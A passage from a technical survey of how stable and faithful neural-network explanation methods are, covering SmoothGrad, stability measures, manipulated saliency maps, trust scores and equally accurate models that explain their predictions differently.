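where $w$ is the list of weights. If each pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w^\top\delta$ is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes. That sum grows with the number of pixels. If the weights are equal and their squares add up to 1, it is 1 for a single pixel but 224 for an image of 224 by 224. Many invisible changes add up to a large one, which fits the finding that the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset had more stable explanations than ImageNet photographs.

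This simple model cannot reproduce the example of the truck and the cloud. Every pixel in its map changes in the same proportion, so the map looks the same as before, and the image change that affects the gradient most also affects the output most. Neither restriction applies to deeper networks. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changes the explanation fastest was often close to perpendicular to the one that changes the prediction fastest. A search can therefore change the explanation a lot without changing the prediction much.

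In most image networks, each unit switches off when its input is negative. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the output of such a network therefore consists of flat pieces joined at creases. The gradient is constant on each piece and changes abruptly at a crease, even though the output is continuous there.

The same reasoning suggests why integrated gradients was more robust. Its attributions must sum to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a reference image. With a single feature, the attribution equals that difference, so in the example it would change by only 0.157. But an image has thousands of pixels and only the total of their attributions is fixed, so a search can still shift importance from one pixel to another.

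### Two ways to measure instability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input and taking the largest ratio nearby:

$$L(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the explanation. Mathematicians call this a local Lipschitz estimate. For the gradient of the example function at $x = 0$, the slope falls by 4 over a distance of 0.157, a ratio of about 25. The largest ratio within that distance is about 29, at $x = 0.117$.

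Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, left out the division. Their measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation within a radius $r$:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|.$$

In the example with $r = 0.157$, looking only at larger values of $x$, this measure is 4. Researchers can estimate it from random samples, and it avoids a problem that ratios have at creases. If the slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a crease, the explanation changes by 1 between two inputs on either side of it, however close they are. Dividing that change by the distance between the inputs gives 500 when they are 0.002 apart and 5,000 when they are 0.0002 apart, so the ratio has no upper limit.

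Some researchers prefer average-sensitivity, which *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) describes as an alternative to max-sensitivity. The average is more useful for estimating how much ordinary camera noise will change a map, and the maximum for estimating how much someone could change it deliberately. Minimizing either one makes no sense as a goal in itself because, as Yeh and colleagues note, an explanation that never changes would get the best score.

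Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used their ratio to compare LIME and SHAP with gradient methods on handwritten digits, and tested only LIME and SHAP on tabular data. They concluded that methods like LIME and SHAP, which query the model on altered copies of the input, tend to be less stable than gradient methods. LIME was especially unstable on the digits. It divides an image into patches and gives weight to only a few, so a slight change to the image can replace one whole patch in the explanation with another. Because LIME and SHAP are slow, the researchers limited the search to 40 tries for these two, compared with 200 for most methods, so the results probably understate how unstable they can be. However, some of LIME's instability may come from its random sampling rather than the change to the image.

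Gradients did poorly on photographs too. An almost invisible change to a picture of a bull mastiff moved the network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map.

### Choosing the explanation in advance

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and decided beforehand what the new map should look like. They took two photographs, such as a dog and a cat, and altered the dog until its map matched the cat's. Their program looked for an image $x'$ that minimised

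$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h(x')$ is the map of the altered image, $h^t$ is the map they wanted, $g$ is the network's output, and $\gamma$ sets how strictly the output must stay the same.

Researchers made barely visible changes to photographs so that each one's explanation map would match a chosen target, such as the map of another picture. They tested six explanation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs each, using a convolutional network called VGG-16. The new maps closely matched their targets, while every predicted label stayed the same and the network's outputs typically changed by about a thousandth. In one demonstration, the map became a line of text stating that the explanation had been manipulated. The method also worked on guided backpropagation, whose maps had stayed largely the same in earlier tests that replaced all of a network's weights.

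Dombrowski and colleagues explain this with the set of all images that get exactly the same output. These images form a surface, much as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. If the gradient turns sharply as an image moves along the surface, the surface must bend sharply. They proved that

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

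for two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface. Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the area, and $d_g$ is the distance between the images along the surface. The proof covers networks whose units have rounded corners instead of sharp ones. The sharper the corners, the larger the curvature can be.

With an added feature, the earlier example becomes $f(x, y) = y - 0.1\sin(20x)$. The output is 0 at both $(0, 0)$ and $(0.157, 0)$, but the gradient changes from $(-2, 1)$ to $(2, 1)$, so the influence of $x$ reverses. The points are 0.157 apart in a straight line and 0.26 apart along the contour, which goes over a hump. Two inputs can therefore look much more alike than the distance in the formula suggests.

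The strongest curvature on the hump is 40, so the formula allows the scaled gradient to change by as much as 10.5. The actual change is 1.8. Two gradients scaled to length 1 can never differ by more than 2, so the bound rules out nothing here. It is useful where the surface curves very little, because there it guarantees that the gradient's direction is stable. This is why Dombrowski and colleagues recommend smoothing the explanation.

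### Whether the method or the model is unstable

The main objection to the test, which Ghorbani and colleagues raised themselves, is that a faithful explanation has to change when the model's behaviour does. The gradient is correct before and after the search, and the two maps differ because the network responds differently. In the example, an explanation that gave the slope as 1 at both points would be more stable than the gradient but wrong about the slope at both.

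Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right answer depends on why someone wants the explanation. An engineer debugging a model should see everything that affected the output, including background noise that happened to matter in one picture. Someone who wants to learn about the thing in the picture needs an explanation that leaves out such noise, and may need it to be more stable than the model. The pathologist is in the second group, because a region that matters only for one exact arrangement of pixels is a poor place for a biopsy, even if the map is faithful.

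The source of the instability matters, though, when choosing between explanation methods. The bank's scoring formula, for example, subtracts 10 points for debts above 11,000 euros. Suppose two applicants have each missed two payments, and one owes 10,900 euros while the other owes 11,100. The model refuses both, with scores of 35.5 and 24.5. SHAP, with the same baseline as in the bank's letter, attributes −32.7 points to the first applicant's debt and −43.3 to the second's. That 10.6-point difference is large for a 200-euro difference in debt, equivalent to 53 points per thousand euros. But it is close to the 11-point difference in score, so SHAP's explanation changed because the model's output did.

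Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, built this comparison into a family of measures called relative stability:

$$\max_{x'}\; \frac{\big\|(e_x - e_{x'})/e_x\big\|}{\max\big(\|\Delta\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}.$$

The numerator is the proportional change in the explanation $e$, calculated feature by feature so that methods that produce large values are not at a disadvantage. In the denominator, $\Delta$ can be the proportional change in the input, the proportional change in the activity of a hidden layer, or the change in the model's output scores. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero, and $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same label.

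They included the hidden layer because a network can reach the same label in different ways. In a small network trained to separate two rings of points, some altered inputs kept their label but produced internal activity more like that of the other class. An explanation that stayed the same for those inputs would fail to reflect that change. On three tables of real data, including the records of 1,000 clients of a German bank, none of the explanation methods they tested was completely stable by any version of the measure.

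Dividing by the change in output can still make a correct explanation look unstable. In the example with two features, the output does not change, so the result is enormous, even though the gradient is right at both points. The hidden-layer version can account for this if the researcher picks a layer whose values differ between the two points.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) count an altered image as similar to the original only if the network's score for the predicted class stays within a set distance of the original score. They had found that noise too slight to see could change the network's prediction. In one test, random changes of up to 0.05 per pixel made a network misclassify about half of the altered copies of an image, and changes of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. To get copies that met their condition, they trained a separate image generator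 for each image.

Kiourti and colleagues then compared well-trained networks with poorly trained ones on digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. On the small photographs, an older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last for a good network and fourth for a bad one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on good and bad networks, which the researchers take as evidence that it measures the method alone. But the order may also stay the same because the measure uses absolute distances, which could make a method that produces large numbers look unstable on every network. The researchers also allowed scores to differ by as much as 5, which is generous, and even identical scores do not guarantee that a network reached them in the same way.

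Other researchers accept that the network is often at fault and try to fix it. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains an image classifier to rely on the same parts of an object after the picture has moved or turned. It argues that repairing only the explanation would leave the network still relying on different parts. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* reports that networks trained to resist deliberate changes had more stable explanations on small datasets but lost this advantage on larger ones. According to *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023), such training also doesn't guarantee stable explanations under every permitted change. The paper instead calculates an upper limit on how much any permitted change can alter the explanation, which a search for the worst change cannot provide.

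### Measurements on newer networks

The early experiments used convolutional networks, but many image models are now vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and let information pass between distant patches at every layer. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) measured the max-sensitivity of 13 explanation methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The networks include ResNet-50, a convolutional network; ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer; and Swin-B, a transformer that mostly exchanges information within small windows of the image. Some of the study's averages follow, and lower numbers mean more stable maps.

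| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.90 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 0.09 | not applicable |

The advantage that integrated gradients had on SqueezeNet appears on ViT-B/16 but not on ResNet-50. LIME is again among the least stable methods. Like LIME, RISE queries the model on altered copies of the image, in its case with random parts hidden, but it had the best average rank among methods that work on every network, so the 2018 conclusion about methods that use altered copies was too broad.

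RISE and attention rollout, which traces how information flows between patches, got their scores at least partly because their maps show very little. On a scale where 0 is a completely even map and values near 1 are highly concentrated, RISE's maps measured between 0.02 and 0.04 and attention rollout's 0.13, compared with 0.76 to 0.90 for LIME's. The RISE and attention rollout maps are close to the constant explanation that Yeh and colleagues warned about.

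The instability of Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, comes largely from the method itself. Grad-CAM++ divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when every patch affects every other, which makes the result very large. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images with ViT-B/16, the median was 2.0, the mean was 18.1 and the worst image reached 523. Plain Grad-CAM had a median of no more than 0.9 on the same network.

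The benchmark tried only three random changes per image, in a single run, and kept the largest effect, so these results are not worst cases. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) compared random noise on ImageNet images with changes chosen without using the network's internal workings. The figures below are for one of its milder settings. The change in a map is the total difference between the old and new maps as a percentage of the old one, so it can exceed 100%.

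| Network and method | Map change, chosen | Map change, noise | Confidence change, chosen | Confidence change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient | 56% | 46% | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| ViT-B/16, gradient | 58% | 30% | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 49% | 42% | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| ViT-B/16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 89% | 41% | 1.4 points | 0.3 points |

The deliberately chosen changes altered ResNet-18's explanations somewhat more than noise did, but they altered the transformer's about twice as much as noise did. A test with noise alone would therefore have made the transformer's explanations look much more stable than they are. The transformer's predictions were more stable than ResNet-18's, but its explanations were not.

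The two studies disagree about ordinary noise. Nishankar and colleagues found gradient maps much less stable on the transformer, while Pesce and colleagues found them more stable on it. The studies used different convolutional networks and different kinds of average, and a few extreme images can dominate a mean like the one in the benchmark. It is therefore still unclear whether transformers have less stable explanations in everyday use.

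Explanations can still be deliberately manipulated on newer kinds of model. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) steered the explanation maps of models based on CLIP, which learns to match pictures with written descriptions, towards chosen targets while the predictions stayed the same. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) repeated a targeted test on the older VGG-16 network, using 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs, and found that its own method, SRD, kept more of the original map than the gradient, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients did.

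## Averaging an explanation to steady it, and what that costs

A small change to an image can produce a very different gradient map. One remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. The averaged map is steadier, but it no longer gives the network's gradient at the original image. Whether that makes it a worse explanation depends on what the reader wants to know.

### How SmoothGrad works

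Gradient maps look grainy, with bright pixels scattered where a person sees nothing of interest. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that the gradients fluctuate with changes to the image that are too small to matter. They moved an image gradually towards a noisy copy that looked identical and tracked the gradients for a single pixel. The gradients changed a great deal, even though the network classified every image along the way correctly.

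Their method adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, repeats this $n$ times and takes the average:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the gradient map of image $x$, and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Smilkov and colleagues got good results when $\sigma$ was 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. A map from 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map. Averaging also works with integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

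Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye. In a sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps marked the object more coherently than the gradient or integrated gradients maps did. This is evidence of plausibility. Smilkov and colleagues conceded that the grainy maps might be the faithful ones, because the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision.

### What averaging does to a slope

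The effect is easy to calculate for the earlier example, $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(20x)$, whose slope is $1 + 2\cos(20x)$. With enough noisy copies, the averaged slope is

$$1 + 2e^{-200\sigma^2}\cos(20x).$$

The sine wave repeats every 0.31 units. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 spreads the copies over its rising and falling parts, so their slopes mostly cancel out when averaged. The last column of the table gives the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the averaged slope and the true one.

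| Standard deviation of the noise | Range of the averaged slope | Its fastest rate of change | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 3 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.21 to 2.21 | 24 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 to 1.27 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.999 to 1.001 | 0.01 | 2.0 |

At a standard deviation of 0.1, the explanation swings around 1 by 0.27 instead of 2 and changes about seven times more slowly, but its error rises from 0 to 1.5. The bottom row is nearly the constant explanation "the slope is 1", which is perfectly stable but doesn't show the wave at all.

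The averaged slope is also the exact slope of another function, $x + 0.0135\sin(20x)$, obtained by averaging the outputs of $f$ in the same way. SmoothGrad therefore correctly explains a smoother model than the one in use. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, 2025) describes SmoothGrad on image networks as removing fine detail from the map by explaining a surrogate, and treats the difference between the surrogate and the network as a loss of faithfulness.

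That counts as a loss only if a faithful explanation has to match the slope at a single point. At $x = 0.157$ the true slope is −1 and the averaged slope is 0.73. If $x$ rises by 0.01, the output falls by about 0.01, as the true slope predicts, while the averaged slope wrongly predicts a rise. But if $x$ rises by 0.5, the output rises by 0.55, whereas the true slope predicts a fall of 0.5. The averaged slope predicts a rise of 0.36, which is too small but in the right direction.

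If the changes to $x$ follow the same bell curve as the noise, the averaged slope predicts the resulting changes in output with the lowest mean squared error of any single slope. Yeh and colleagues found that the explanation with the best score on a measure of faithfulness based on substantial changes to the input is, loosely, a combination of SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. So averaging can make an explanation more faithful about larger changes, although it makes it less faithful about tiny ones.

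### When stability costs nothing

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that an explanation's stability depends on the stability of the model it explains, so a robust model's explanations are already stable. For other models, they proved that averaging the model's behaviour over nearby inputs makes explanations strictly more stable, but argued that an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more stable. They say this argument holds for any model, and they proved the trade-off for SmoothGrad. Their experiments with six explanation methods and four network designs supported the theory.

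In the example, if training had produced $x + 0.0135\sin(20x)$, the plain gradient would be as stable as SmoothGrad's average is now, with no error. Where the slope hardly varies nearby, averaging introduces little error but also adds little stability.

However, "robust" has to mean more than steady predictions. *SAFARI* (Huang, 2023) shows that limiting how fast the gradient changes helps to limit how much the output can change, so reducing curvature can steady both the gradient and the output. A steady output does not guarantee a steady gradient, because the output of $f$ stays close to a straight line while its slope changes sign.

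Several training methods therefore act on the slopes directly. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) object to measuring stability by the overall distance between two explanations, because people usually see only the few highest-ranked features. In one of their examples, with features such as savings, income and age, they compare two altered explanations with the original. The one closer to the original by overall distance kept only two of its top three features, while the more distant one kept all three.

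Their method, R2ET, trains the model to minimise

$$L_{\text{cls}} \;-\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k}\,\sum_{j > k} \big(I_i(x) - I_j(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda_2\,\|H(x)\|.$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The second makes training widen the gap between the top $k$ features and the rest, where $I_i$ is the importance of the $i$-th most important feature. The third penalises curvature. When the gap is wide, the slopes have to change a lot before two features swap places, and low curvature makes them change slowly. For instance, if the gap between two features is 0.5 and can shrink by at most 10 for each unit of change in the input, no change smaller than 0.05 can reverse their order.

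"Free" in the title refers mainly to computing time. R2ET adds two backward passes to each training step. The usual alternative, adversarial training, searches for the most damaging change to every training example and may need 40 steps for each. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, 2023), an earlier paper on the method, reports that the models kept their accuracy. Unlike SmoothGrad, R2ET changes the model, so the explanation can still match the model that people use. But it rewards a model for relying on a few features much more than on the others, which may not suit every problem.

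Training that makes explanations more stable can also make predictions worse. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) predicted malnutrition levels in regions of Madagascar from 83 features, with only 208 training records. They trained one neural network normally and another with standard techniques to keep it from memorising its data. The second network's SHAP explanations were more stable, scoring 0.75 instead of 0.69 on a scale where 1 means that noise has no effect. But its AUC, which measures how well a model separates the classes and is 1 for a perfect model, was 0.888, compared with 0.999 for the first network.

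Averaging also affects stability under retraining. Ye (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, found that SmoothGrad's noise makes maps less sensitive to which examples were in the training data, but again somewhat less faithful. Averaging the explanations of several separately trained models is a different technique.

### Choosing the balance directly

With SmoothGrad, a user who wants more stability can only increase the noise and hope. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, instead write down each desired property as a loss, a number that is lower when the explanation is better, and search for the explanations with the lowest weighted total:

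$$\lambda_F \sum_n \|w_n - \nabla f(x_n)\|^2 + \lambda_R \sum_{n,m} s_{nm}\|w_n - w_m\|^2 + \lambda_S \sum_n \sum_{d,e} t_{de}\,(w_{nd} - w_{ne})^2 + \lambda_C \sum_n \|w_n\|_1.$$

Here $w_n$ is the explanation for input $x_n$, a list with one number $w_{nd}$ for each feature $d$. The first term measures unfaithfulness as the explanation's distance from the true gradient $\nabla f(x_n)$. The second measures instability as how much the explanations of two inputs differ, with $s_{nm}$ giving more weight to similar inputs. The third encourages smoothness within a single explanation by penalising different numbers for similar features, such as neighbouring pixels, where $t_{de}$ is the similarity between features $d$ and $e$. The last adds up the absolute values of all the numbers, to favour explanations in which many features get zero. The user sets the four weights $\lambda$.

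The four losses can all be zero only if the model is linear. The first is zero only when every explanation equals the gradient at its input, and the second is zero only when all the explanations are the same, so the gradient has to be the same everywhere. Even in a linear model, if the weights are 3 and 5, the smoothness loss is zero only if the explanation gives both features the same number, and the complexity loss is zero only if it gives both of them zero. Any useful explanation therefore leaves at least one of the four losses above zero.

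Tadesse and colleagues compared direct optimisation with SmoothGrad and LIME, mostly on simple formulas with three inputs. For many of the formulas, only direct optimisation covered the full range of best compromises between faithfulness and stability. It had an advantage because it minimises the same losses used to evaluate the methods. More tellingly, adding noise to SmoothGrad or widening LIME's neighbourhood sometimes made the explanation both less faithful and less stable.

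SmoothGrad's failures follow from the formulas. For $x^3$, the slope is $3x^2$, and averaging adds $3\sigma^2$ to it at every input. The differences between explanations stay the same, so stability doesn't improve, but every slope is too high. At $x = 0$, where the slope is zero, SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 1 gives 3. For $e^x$, averaging multiplies every slope by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. With the same noise, each slope is 65% too high, and so are the differences between them.

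In the main experiments, Tadesse and colleagues gave every pair of inputs the same similarity, however far apart they were. The best compromise then moves every slope the same fraction of the way towards the average slope. SmoothGrad does the same for the line with a wave, so in that case it is about as good as direct optimisation. Averaging suppresses wiggles in the slope, but it doesn't help when the slope drifts steadily in one direction. For example, the slope for missed payments in the bank's scoring formula is −2 times the debt, and averaging would leave it unchanged.

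Tan and Tian's proof that blending gives strictly more stable explanations can be reconciled with these cases if stability means the worst case over every input the noise can reach. An average can't change faster than the fastest-changing slope it combines. But at a particular input it can change faster than the original explanation did, because it includes steeper parts of the function from nearby.

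Direct optimisation also takes more work than averaging, because stability is a relation between explanations and the program cannot optimise one without considering those of other inputs. To explain new inputs, Tadesse and colleagues treat the known gradients as noisy measurements of an underlying explanation and fit a smooth function through them. They also did this with ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. In an example image, more noise in SmoothGrad changed the balance between faithfulness and stability but did not make neighbouring pixels more alike. "Noisy" can therefore mean that a map changes too much between similar inputs or that its neighbouring pixels differ too much, and SmoothGrad addresses only the first fault.

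### Whether a stable explanation is more likely to be true

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that stability and faithfulness support each other, and that a robust explanation should help to uncover what causes a model's behaviour. Their example is a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor". Suppose that all the doctors in its training data are men and all the men are doctors, and that a single unit in the network triggers the masculine form. The unit may detect doctors, which would make the model biased, or it may detect men. Both explanations fit every sentence like those in the training data, so finding out which one is wrong requires different sentences, such as ones about a male teacher.

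Lee and colleagues argue for this without running an experiment, and they define robustness differently. They call a claim about the model robust if it still holds for new inputs and when someone repeats the analysis. Testing for this can eliminate false claims and doesn't change the ones that survive, whereas SmoothGrad replaces the original claim with one that varies less. So passing a stability test can be evidence that an explanation is faithful, even though forcing an explanation to be stable can make it less faithful. Lee and colleagues also call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient, since a false explanation can pass if the new inputs resemble the old ones.

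Stability and faithfulness can also improve together when the instability comes from the explanation method's own random sampling. For example, with 50 noisy copies and a standard deviation of 0.1, SmoothGrad's estimate of the averaged slope at $x = 0$ is typically off by about 0.2 in either direction, which is nearly as large as the remaining swing of 0.27. With 5,000 copies, the typical error falls to 0.02, so the explanation varies less from run to run and is closer to the averaged slope it is supposed to measure. The trade-off applies only to instability that comes from the model, because removing it means leaving out something the model does.

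### Auditing and what-if questions

Setting the weights requires some idea of which properties help with which tasks. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. They wrote the models as mathematical functions, so they knew the right answer to every question. They then constructed four kinds of explanation, each as faithful as its constraints allowed. The first had no constraints, the second had to stay the same across inputs, the third had to use few features, and the fourth had to meet both requirements.

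The participants treated imaginary aliens and received the explanation as advice from an alien researcher, so that neither medical knowledge nor opinions about AI would affect the results. In the auditing task, they decided whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait in a diagnosis. In the what-if task, they decided whether a patient's risk score had gone up or down after one measurement changed. In a third task, they predicted the model's output. Each participant studied 10 solved examples and then answered 30 questions.

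Faithful explanations clearly beat each of the other three kinds for auditing. The forbidden trait often had a small influence, such as 0.05, and participants learned to check whether the number shown for it was exactly zero. Averaging is risky for auditing. Suppose an applicant's age, on some suitable scale $z$, affects a bank's model only through the term $0.1\sin(20z)$. The true slope for age can be as high as 2, but SmoothGrad with a standard deviation of 0.2 would never give a value above 0.001, and an auditor would probably conclude that the model doesn't use age.

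For what-if questions, Nofshin and colleagues used a function shaped like the earlier example, a steady trend with a wave on top. They expected stable explanations to do best because these show the trend, which decides most questions about larger changes. The results support this less firmly, because among all participants stable explanations beat only the kind that used few features. They beat the faithful kind only when the researchers compared the better-scoring half of each group, which can exaggerate a difference. Some participants with stable explanations also did well by ignoring them and working out the pattern from the solved examples. The researchers suggest that an explanation that never changes is easier to ignore.

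The study was small. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving a median of 10 people for each combination of task and explanation. The researchers also used simulated participants to pick many of the questions, favouring those where the explanation they expected to perform best would help most. The evidence that auditors need faithful explanations is therefore fairly good for a simple task, but the advantage of stable explanations for what-if questions is plausible but uncertain.

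### A single trust score

Ralinirina and colleagues propose a simpler way to assess explanations. They calculate a Trust Score,

$$T = \alpha R + \beta F, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1,$$

where $R$ is input stability, $F$ is faithfulness, and both weights are 0.5 unless the user changes them. To measure $R$, they add noise to the input 10 times and compare how each explanation divides importance among the features. To measure $F$, they replace the $k$ highest-ranked features with their average values, for several values of $k$, and calculate

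$$F_k = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|},$$

where $x_{\setminus k}$ is the altered input. They tested SHAP and LIME on three kinds of model trained on the Madagascar data.

A single score makes comparison easy, and the paper acknowledges that the choice of weights is a matter of judgement. It suggests giving more weight to stability for non-technical staff and more to faithfulness for regulators. Nofshin and colleagues' auditing results support the second suggestion. They also show the problem with the default of equal weights, under which an explanation that misses the forbidden feature can still score well if it is stable. The weights should depend on the task, which a person's job title may not reveal. For example, a field worker who wants to know whether a model relied on the wrong indicator is also auditing it.

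An uninformative explanation can also score well. For some records, SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero because the model, a set of decision trees built with a program called XGBoost, predicted with almost complete confidence. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added the same tiny amount to each feature's importance, which made all the features in these explanations equally important. If the original values all stay at zero when noise is added, the explanation is perfectly stable. XGBoost with SHAP had the highest stability score of all, 0.978, and a Trust Score of 0.799. Ralinirina and colleagues recognise that these explanations are uninformative, but readers can't tell this from the single score.

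The faithfulness formula has a more basic problem. According to the paper, a value near 1 means that removing the top features noticeably changes the prediction, but under the formula it means the prediction barely changes. If removing them lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.1, $F_k$ is 0.11, and if removing them changes nothing, it is 1. The score therefore rewards explanations that highlight features that barely affect the model's prediction.

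This changes which explanation scores higher. For the normally trained neural network, the published scores are 0.81 for LIME and 0.73 for SHAP. Replacing LIME's top three features changed the network's output by 1.6%, compared with 16% for SHAP's, so by this test SHAP had found the more influential features. With the faithfulness part of the score reversed to match its description, SHAP scores 0.47 and LIME 0.43. The order still depends on the weights, since LIME would score higher again if stability counted for more than about 73% of the total.

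Tadesse and colleagues also use a weighted sum of properties, but they choose the weights for a task before producing the explanation and can still report each loss separately. An auditor could first set a minimum level of faithfulness, then compare stability only among the explanations that reach it. For a what-if question, the explanation has to be faithful for changes of the size the person has in mind. An applicant considering paying off 2,000 euros needs an explanation that predicts the effect of paying off that amount, even if it is slightly wrong about the effect of paying off one euro.

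## Correlated inputs and equally accurate models that explain themselves differently

Suppose a bank scores applicants on only two inputs, yearly income and the tax paid on it, both in thousands of euros. Everyone pays a flat 40% of their income in tax. The score is a weighted sum of the two inputs, which is about as transparent as a model can be. The table applies three possible sets of weights to an applicant who earns 30,000 euros and pays 12,000 in tax.

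| Weight on income | Weight on tax | Points from income | Points from tax | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 9 | −6 | 3 |

All three formulas give each real applicant the same score, a tenth of their income. But with the weights (0.1, 0) only income counts, with (0, 0.25) only tax counts, and with (0.3, −0.5) income raises the score while tax lowers it. Each set of weights is a completely faithful explanation of its own formula. Infinitely many other formulas produce the same scores, because any weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that satisfy $w_1 + 0.4w_2 = 0.1$ will do so.

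The bank cannot choose among these formulas by testing their accuracy, because they make the same predictions, and therefore the same mistakes, on every past loan it checks. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several theories equally well.

The formulas would give different scores if the tax rate changed. If it fell to 30%, the same person would pay 9,000 euros in tax and the three scores would be 3, 2.25 and 4.5. So the explanations describe real differences between the formulas, but those differences only affect scores for combinations of income and tax that the bank has never seen.

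### More inputs leave more freedom

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proved a general version of this that also covers neural networks. Suppose each input consists of $D$ numbers but the data vary in only $d$ independent directions. For the bank, $D$ is 2 and $d$ is 1, because income and tax rise together along a line. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $D$ is 150,528. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, so researchers expect $d$ to be far smaller for real photographs.

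A model's outputs on the data determine its slopes in only $d$ of the $D$ input directions, those in which the data vary. Anders and colleagues showed that for any model and any target explanation, there is another model that has exactly the same outputs on the data and a gradient close to the target. The mean squared error between the gradient and the target is at most $d/D$.

The bound comes from counting. If every slope is scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, each of the $d$ fixed slopes can differ from its target by at most 1, and all the others can match theirs exactly. The bound is weak for the bank's formula, at 1/2, but for photographs that varied in 1,000 directions it would be less than 0.007, so the explanation could be made to match almost any target. A new test set wouldn't help if its photographs varied in the same directions.

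The theorem establishes which models exist but not which of them training will produce. It also assumes that the data vary only along the $d$ directions, whereas real data usually contain some noise in other directions. Still, the undetermined slopes have little effect on accuracy, so the starting weights and other details of the training procedure set them. A company could also choose these slopes deliberately to make a discriminatory model look fair.

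Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of an explanation that lies along the directions in which the data vary. For the bank, that direction is (1, 0.4), and all three sets of weights reduce to about (0.086, 0.034). The explanation then doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of formula, but it also doesn't show that one of the formulas gives income no weight.

### Training the same model again

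The random numbers used in training can determine which of these formulas a bank ends up with, without anyone choosing it. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained sets of 100 networks that differed in only one respect: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They compared networks of nearly equal accuracy, using only inputs for which both networks predicted the same class, and measured the share of top-ranked features that the two had in common.

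On three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap between the networks' explanations, even though it also left the fewest networks close to the best accuracy. A developer who finds only a few equally accurate models therefore can't assume that their explanations will agree. The source of randomness mattered less on two sets of small images.

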